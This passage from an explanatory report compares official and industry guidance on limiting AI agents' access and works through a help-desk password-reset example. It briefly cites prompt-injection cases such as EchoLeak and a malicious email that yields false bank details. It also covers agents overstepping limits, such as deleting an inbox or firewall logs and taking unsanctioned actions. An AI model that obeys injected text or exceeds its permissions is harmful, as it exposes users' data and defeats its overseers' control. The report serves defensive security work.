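| Summer Yue's inbox | Could have prevented the deletions if software enforced it | Shows which messages to restore | Prevents further deletions |
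| The private code in GitLost | Could have prevented the public comment | Shows which files leaked | Cannot recall the files |
| The theft of Drift's tokens | No effect, since the thieves did not need the agent | The connected services' logs show what the thieves took | Ends the theft once somebody revokes the tokens |
| A false summary of a supplier's bank details | No effect, since the user makes the payment | Leads investigators to the malicious email | No effect after the payment |

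In the last case, the agent takes no action that a gate could hold, so the user has to check the bank details with the supplier. At the Washington conference, Dan Carroll of Dell Federal recommended that staff verify sensitive requests by calling back on a number they already know. That would work here even if no software had detected the attack.

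## What do official bodies and practitioners recommend, and where do they disagree?

Government agencies, training organisations and security vendors have published advice on how much access agents should have. They agree on many of the controls described so far, such as a separate identity for each agent, checks outside the model and human approval for the most harmful actions. They disagree mainly about how much an agent should be able to access once those controls are in place.

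### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and considering whether to simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of automating it.

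The agencies worry that an agent will end up with more privilege than its job needs because it was misconfigured, inherited a role or was granted too much access at the start. Their examples include a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn about keys that never change or that several agents share, because anyone who steals one can pass as a trusted agent.

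The guidance includes several invented scenarios. The table gives three of them, with the recommended controls that seem most likely to prevent the harm.

| Agent | What goes wrong | Controls that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Handles procurement, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate | Minimal permissions, and a person's approval for payments |
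| Sorts customer support tickets | An attacker takes over a scheduling component and exploits permission decisions left over from start-up to reach accounts, billing and refunds | A fresh permission check on every request, and barriers between agents |
| Installs security updates, and can write anywhere on a device | A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, so it deletes them | Write access only where updates go, and a hold on requests to delete logs |

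The agencies want an agent to prove its identity before every privileged action. They would bar agents from changing their own permissions or deciding which of their actions need approval. For high-impact work they recommend *just-in-time* credentials, which an agent receives for one task and loses when the task ends. Many organisations fall far short of these controls. In a survey cited by the SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, 74% of organisations ran agents that needed their own credentials, and 92% did not replace those credentials at least every 90 days.

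The guidance has no legal force of its own. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the six, only "encouraged" organisations to adopt it. In a disclaimer, the agencies state that it is not legal advice and that they accept no liability for losses. A regulator or a customer's contract could still make parts of it binding. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, counts more than 100 recommendations and suggests that companies consider them alongside their business priorities and risk tolerance. The agencies do not rank the recommendations, so a small company has to decide for itself where to start.

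### Advice from SANS, AWS and OWASP

In September 2026, SANS and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered guidance to companies that run or are building agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes the guidance's most important rule, *default-deny*, under which ordinary software, like Progent, refuses every tool call that nobody has explicitly allowed. Under the guidance, a person must approve high-impact actions however confident the agent is, but low-impact actions can go ahead unattended if confidence is high.

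The confidence condition adds little, since the security agent that mistook a mail program's logins for an attack did so with 95% confidence. The condition is acceptable here only because it applies to actions that can do little harm.

SANS and AWS also recommend recording an agent's normal behaviour for at least 30 days before tuning the rules that detect unusual activity, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security notes that those agents are already running during that period. An organisation could limit them to reading and proposing actions until it ends.

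Four of the five people who wrote this guidance work for AWS. One of them, Gee Rittenhouse, oversees three AWS security products and promotes all three in *Agentic security*, his AWS post announcing the guidance. This commercial interest isn't a reason to reject the advice to deny access by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended in 1975.

OWASP (2025), a community that publishes free security guidance for software developers, lists the ten main risks for agentic applications. They include attackers hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools, and abusing its identity and privileges. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the accompanying principle of *least agency*, which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This goes beyond least privilege, because an agent that must ask before deleting files is much less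 dangerous than one with the same permission that can delete them at once.

More than 100 people contributed to OWASP's list, and its reviewers included people from NIST and the European Commission. Security companies were also heavily involved. One of the list's leaders works for Tenable, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* advertises the company's products against all ten risks. The risks are real, but before paying for a product to address one, a buyer should check whether withdrawing a permission would deal with it.

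### Should agents stay out of sensitive systems?

Taken literally, the Five Eyes advice rules out most email agents, because almost any mailbox contains sensitive information. By contrast, AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's response to a NIST consultation, argues that the benefits of agents clearly outweigh the risks in many domains. AWS would let agents work with valuable production data, provided that a person makes the final decision on any change.

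The agencies recommend that several agents approve a moderate-stakes action, and that a person also approve a high-stakes one. Neither control would be needed if agents did only low-risk work, so the agencies themselves do not follow the literal reading. In their conclusion, they also use milder wording, telling organisations to begin with low-risk tasks.

One of the six, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), issued interim advice in August after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). According to DIGIT, the NCSC recommends human oversight and technical controls for higher-risk uses, which implies that it accepts some of those uses. The Australian Signals Directorate has argued that defenders need to adopt AI tools at least as quickly as attackers do.

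I think AWS is closer to right, because a system's sensitivity is a poor guide to what an agent could do in it. An agent that can only read error rates from a production system is safer than one that tidies a shared folder containing the last copy of a password. The name of the task is also a poor guide. Installing updates sounds routine, but the agent in the scenario could delete firewall logs.

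The NCSC offered a more useful test in May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it advises that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Many agents with access to low-risk systems would fail that test, and a few with narrow access to sensitive systems would pass.

### Should an agent ever hold as much access as its user?

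SANS and AWS hold that an agent should have no more access than the user it works for. If an employee cannot open a record in the company's own application, the agent should not be able to retrieve it for them. Ordinary software should apply this limit to the search itself, before any results reach the model. The Five Eyes agencies are stricter and would limit the agent to the minimum access its task requires.

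An organisation needs to limit an agent by both the user's permissions and the task. The employee in the update scenario was not in the privileged IT group, so checking the employee's permissions would have prevented the log deletion. But if an administrator's agent tried to delete the same logs to free up space, only a limit based on the task would stop it.

An assistant that searches everything its user can read is the best candidate for having the same access as the user. Nobody knows in advance which document will answer a question, so narrower access would often exclude the right one. Giving the assistant the user's full read access is reasonable if it reads only on request and has no way to send data out. This reasoning doesn't apply to making changes, because the user generally knows which change they want and software can grant permission for it when they ask.

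Narrowing access for each request can take extra work, even on the platforms of companies that recommend it. AWS explains that the role it assigns to a running agent applies to everything the agent does. Developers cannot narrow that role for a single request through settings alone, so they have to write code that obtains a more restricted temporary credential.

### Do agents need new rules?

Suppliers disagree, sometimes within the same company, about whether agents need a new approach to security. In a session it sponsored at a SANS event, Microsoft called the gap between existing controls and the risks of agents "architectural", but it presented its remedy as an extension of *zero trust*, an established approach in which systems check every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. AWS's *Four security principles* argues that agents do not require a new security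 paradigm, while another AWS post calls for "fundamentally different security approaches". Both companies sell established security products and newer ones for agents, so either position serves their commercial interests.

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but concede that rules designed for people do not always work for agents. NIST's project on agent identity may eventually show how far existing standards can apply to them.

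The incidents in earlier sections mostly support the old rules. Narrower tokens would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS and reduced the theft from Drift's customers. EchoLeak is a harder case, because Copilot was allowed to read both the malicious email and the confidential data. An organisation has to control what a stranger's text can influence to prevent that kind of attack, and ordinary permissions do not do this.

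Even so, an organisation that has neglected the old rules will probably gain more from applying them than from buying something new. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs similarly told government bodies facing AI-assisted attacks to fix long-neglected fundamentals, and that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected.

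### Do tight limits cost more than they save?

A serious case for broad access is hard to find. AWS comes closest, but its evidence that agents help is their rapid adoption, which shows what buyers expect rather than what they have gained. Zaitsev, an executive at the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that there was "almost no conceivable way" for security teams to keep up without agents. Both companies sell products for this market, and their arguments support using agents, not giving them every permission. AWS calls external limits a precondition for getting value from agents responsibly.

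The strongest practical argument for broad access is that it lets people start work. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI Building Not Security for AI Buildings*, a practitioner admits to giving himself administrator access at first and narrowing it later. Limits can also be too tight. One SANS conference session covers data-theft controls so aggressive that they stop AI systems from retrieving the documents they need. The same session covers agents with "God-Mode" accounts, so organisations evidently grant too much access as well as too little.

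The best evidence on lost work comes from the tests described earlier, in which agents completed only slightly fewer tasks with Progent and SEAGENT but could complete far fewer with IsolateGPT. The amount of lost work therefore depends heavily on how well the limits are designed. These benchmarks did not, however, measure the work of maintaining the rules over a long period.

Figures on how much harm limits prevent are no better. AWS cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations reporting AI-related security incidents lacked proper AI access controls, and a McKinsey estimate that only 10% of organisations govern AI. If roughly 90% of all organisations lack such controls, the 97% figure is very weak evidence that the controls work.

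A company can still calculate how much a limit must reduce risk to justify its cost. Suppose a limit takes two hours of staff time a week, at $40 an hour for 50 weeks, or $4,000 a year. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $200,000 accident by two percentage points. Few companies have data on that chance, so two people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether the limit is worth having. If the accident would close the company, a much higher cost is justified.

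AWS suggests relaxing an agent's limits as evidence builds up. An organisation would record what the agent recommended, what a person decided and what happened. If the record stayed good, the person would review that type of action afterwards instead of approving it in advance.

Relying on an agent's record is sensible for frequent, minor actions but much weaker for rare disasters. After 300 recommendations without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 recommendations without a mistake. A record from ordinary work may also contain no attacks, and approvals from a tired reviewer prove little. AWS accepts that some limits should stay in place for the foreseeable future, however good the agent's record.

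Ziv Karliner, who runs the agent security company Pillar Security, sets a stricter condition in SC Media. Before giving an agent more autonomy, he would require realistic attack tests showing that it stays within its permissions, that attempted violations are detected and stopped, and that staff can shut it down. He would let an agent choose how to do a task but not which systems it may enter. For example, an agent that reconciles invoices could read financial records and propose corrections, but would need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details.

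### Five questions about each permission

The published advice has enough in common to support a short procedure. For each permission an agent would hold, an organisation can ask:

1. What is the worst action it allows? The answer should cover everything the tools and credential permit, whatever the task. If the organisation could not absorb the loss, it should withhold the permission.
2. Can someone fully undo that action? If not, the agent should only propose it, or wait for a person's approval.
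3. Could an outsider have written anything the agent reads? If so, the organisation should assume that the outsider can choose both the action and its target.
4. How long could the harm go unnoticed? Caps should be low enough for staff to reverse everything the agent could do in that time. SANS and AWS suggest a related measure, *attack surface minutes*, which is how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it.
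5. How much more would the agent achieve than with a narrower permission? If the difference is small, the organisation should choose the narrower one.

Value comes last because a useful task does not make an unaffordable loss acceptable.

### A help-desk agent that resets passwords

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees wants an agent to read help-desk tickets and reset passwords. Staff currently spend almost seven hours a day on 40 resets, at ten minutes each. Locked-out employees cannot sign in to the ticket system, so it accepts requests by email, which anyone can send.

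With a help-desk administrator's usual permission, the agent could set a new password on almost any account and email it to whoever asked. An impostor could write as the finance director, claim that her phone is broken and receive the new password. The company could reset it again in a minute, but it could not take back the files the impostor had copied. If this happened at 6 p.m. on a Friday, she might not notice until 9 a.m. on Monday. The company should refuse this permission despite the time it would save.

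A narrower tool removes most of the danger. The agent supplies only an employee number, and ordinary software sends a password reset link to the phone already registered for that account. The agent never sees the link and cannot change the phone number. The software rejects requests for administrators, finance staff and service accounts, and allows at most ten resets an hour. Anyone who has also lost their phone has to ask a person for the reset, because an impostor would claim to have lost it too.

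The help-desk manager and the security manager could still reasonably disagree about this tool.

| | Help-desk manager | Security manager |
|---|---|---|
| Worst action | An employee gets an unwanted link | An employee gives the link to someone posing as the help desk, who then opens shared files |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, with another reset | Not if the intruder has copied files |
| Untrusted content | A ticket cannot change where the link goes | A stranger can choose who gets a link, and when |
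| Time to notice | Minutes, because the employee's phone shows the message | Days, if the employee believes the caller |
| Value | Almost seven hours of work a day | Very little, since a self-service page could send the same links |

The help-desk manager would let the agent start password resets by itself at any hour. The security manager would give it no reset permission and have it reply with the address of the self-service page. The published advice doesn't settle this disagreement. The Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve "system resets", but they probably mean machines and services. The SANS and AWS rule depends on whether resetting an ordinary employee's password counts as high-impact.

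They disagree mostly about how employees behave, which the company can test. For a month, the agent could direct everyone to the self-service page while staff count how many people still need help. If the page handles 36 of the 40 daily resets, the extra permission would save only 40 minutes a day, and I would side with the security manager. If it handles ten, the permission would save five hours a day, and the help-desk manager would have the better case, provided few employees give their link to a caller in a test.
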